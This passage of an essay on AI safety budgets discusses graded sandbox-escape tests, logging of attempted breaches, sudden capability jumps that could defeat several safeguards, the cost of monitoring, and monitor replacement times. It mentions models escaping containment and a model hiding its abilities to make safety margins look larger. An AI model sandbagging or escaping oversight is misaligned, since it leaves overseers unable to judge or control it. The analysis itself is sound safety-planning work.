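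Cryptographers attack versions of a cipher with fewer rounds, which gives them early warning of weakness in the full cipher without the attacker's cooperation. A developer could likewise build a series of increasingly strong sandboxes, order its models to break out, and record the strongest sandbox they escape. OpenAI already has teams of its strongest models attack its containment. A graded series would also measure how much safety margin remains, although a model that hides its ability would make the margin look larger than it is.

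Mowshowitz proposes another easy way to get warnings. He wants OpenAI to record an incident whenever a model intends or attempts something forbidden, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. If a developer records only successful breaches, its records give no warning before a safeguard fails.

### If capability jumps

All of this arithmetic assumes gradual progress, but progress may not be gradual. Nothing in GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range, for example, indicated that its successor would succeed. Anthropic's risk report bases part of its argument on the company's experience with earlier models, but it also lists as a limitation that capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

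Abandoning the budget for this reason would be a mistake, since a developer without one is no better protected against jumps and is worse prepared for steady growth. But the plan should state gradual progress as a separate premise and put a number on it. For example, it could state that no model will have more than twice the horizon of the last one tested. If a new model exceeds that limit, every budget that relied on the premise lapses at once, and the developer holds the model back until it has retested each safeguard.

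Developers can also make the premise more likely to be true by testing more often. If a model's horizon grows steadily and quadruples over a training run, it rises by about 19 per cent between tests when the developer tests eight evenly spaced checkpoints. An ability that appears suddenly between two checkpoints would still go undetected until the next test, but it would have less time to do harm.

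A single jump could still defeat all five safeguards. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, a developer could meet Clymer and colleagues' example standard of 0.1 per cent only if such a failure led to catastrophe no more than one time in fifty. If the developer can't show this, a more careful forecast of the doubling time won't help. It has to take smaller steps, limit what the model could reach after a total failure, or not build the model.

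### What margin costs

Greater caution takes substantial resources. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the model use it monitors, and it reports that the stronger security has come at great cost and delayed its research. Nobody can say how many doublings of margin the monitoring has added, whereas a cipher designer can calculate how much protection a longer key adds against brute force.

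Waiting is the other way to gain margin. If horizons double every four months, a developer who wants one more doubling of margin must work with models four months behind what it could build. According to Mathur, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei considers even six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. A company that waits for one more doubling could therefore lose its lead. If a less careful rival took the lead, waiting might make the world less safe.

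In November 2026, OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for shared standards. Such standards could let companies keep a larger margin without falling behind each other, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

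The budget also needs a unit of measurement. OpenAI favours a combination of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A budget in perplexity would therefore understate capability gains from better use of the same model, which make up much of an elicitation gap.

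Shortening the replacement time may be cheaper than adding margin. In the example, cutting it from three months to one adds two months of slack. To gain the same slack by strengthening the monitor, the developer would have to raise its breaking point from 64 hours to about 90. The developer can shorten the replacement time by building the next monitor in advance and testing it alongside the current one. It pays for two monitors for a while, but it doesn't have to hold back its models while engineers build the second.
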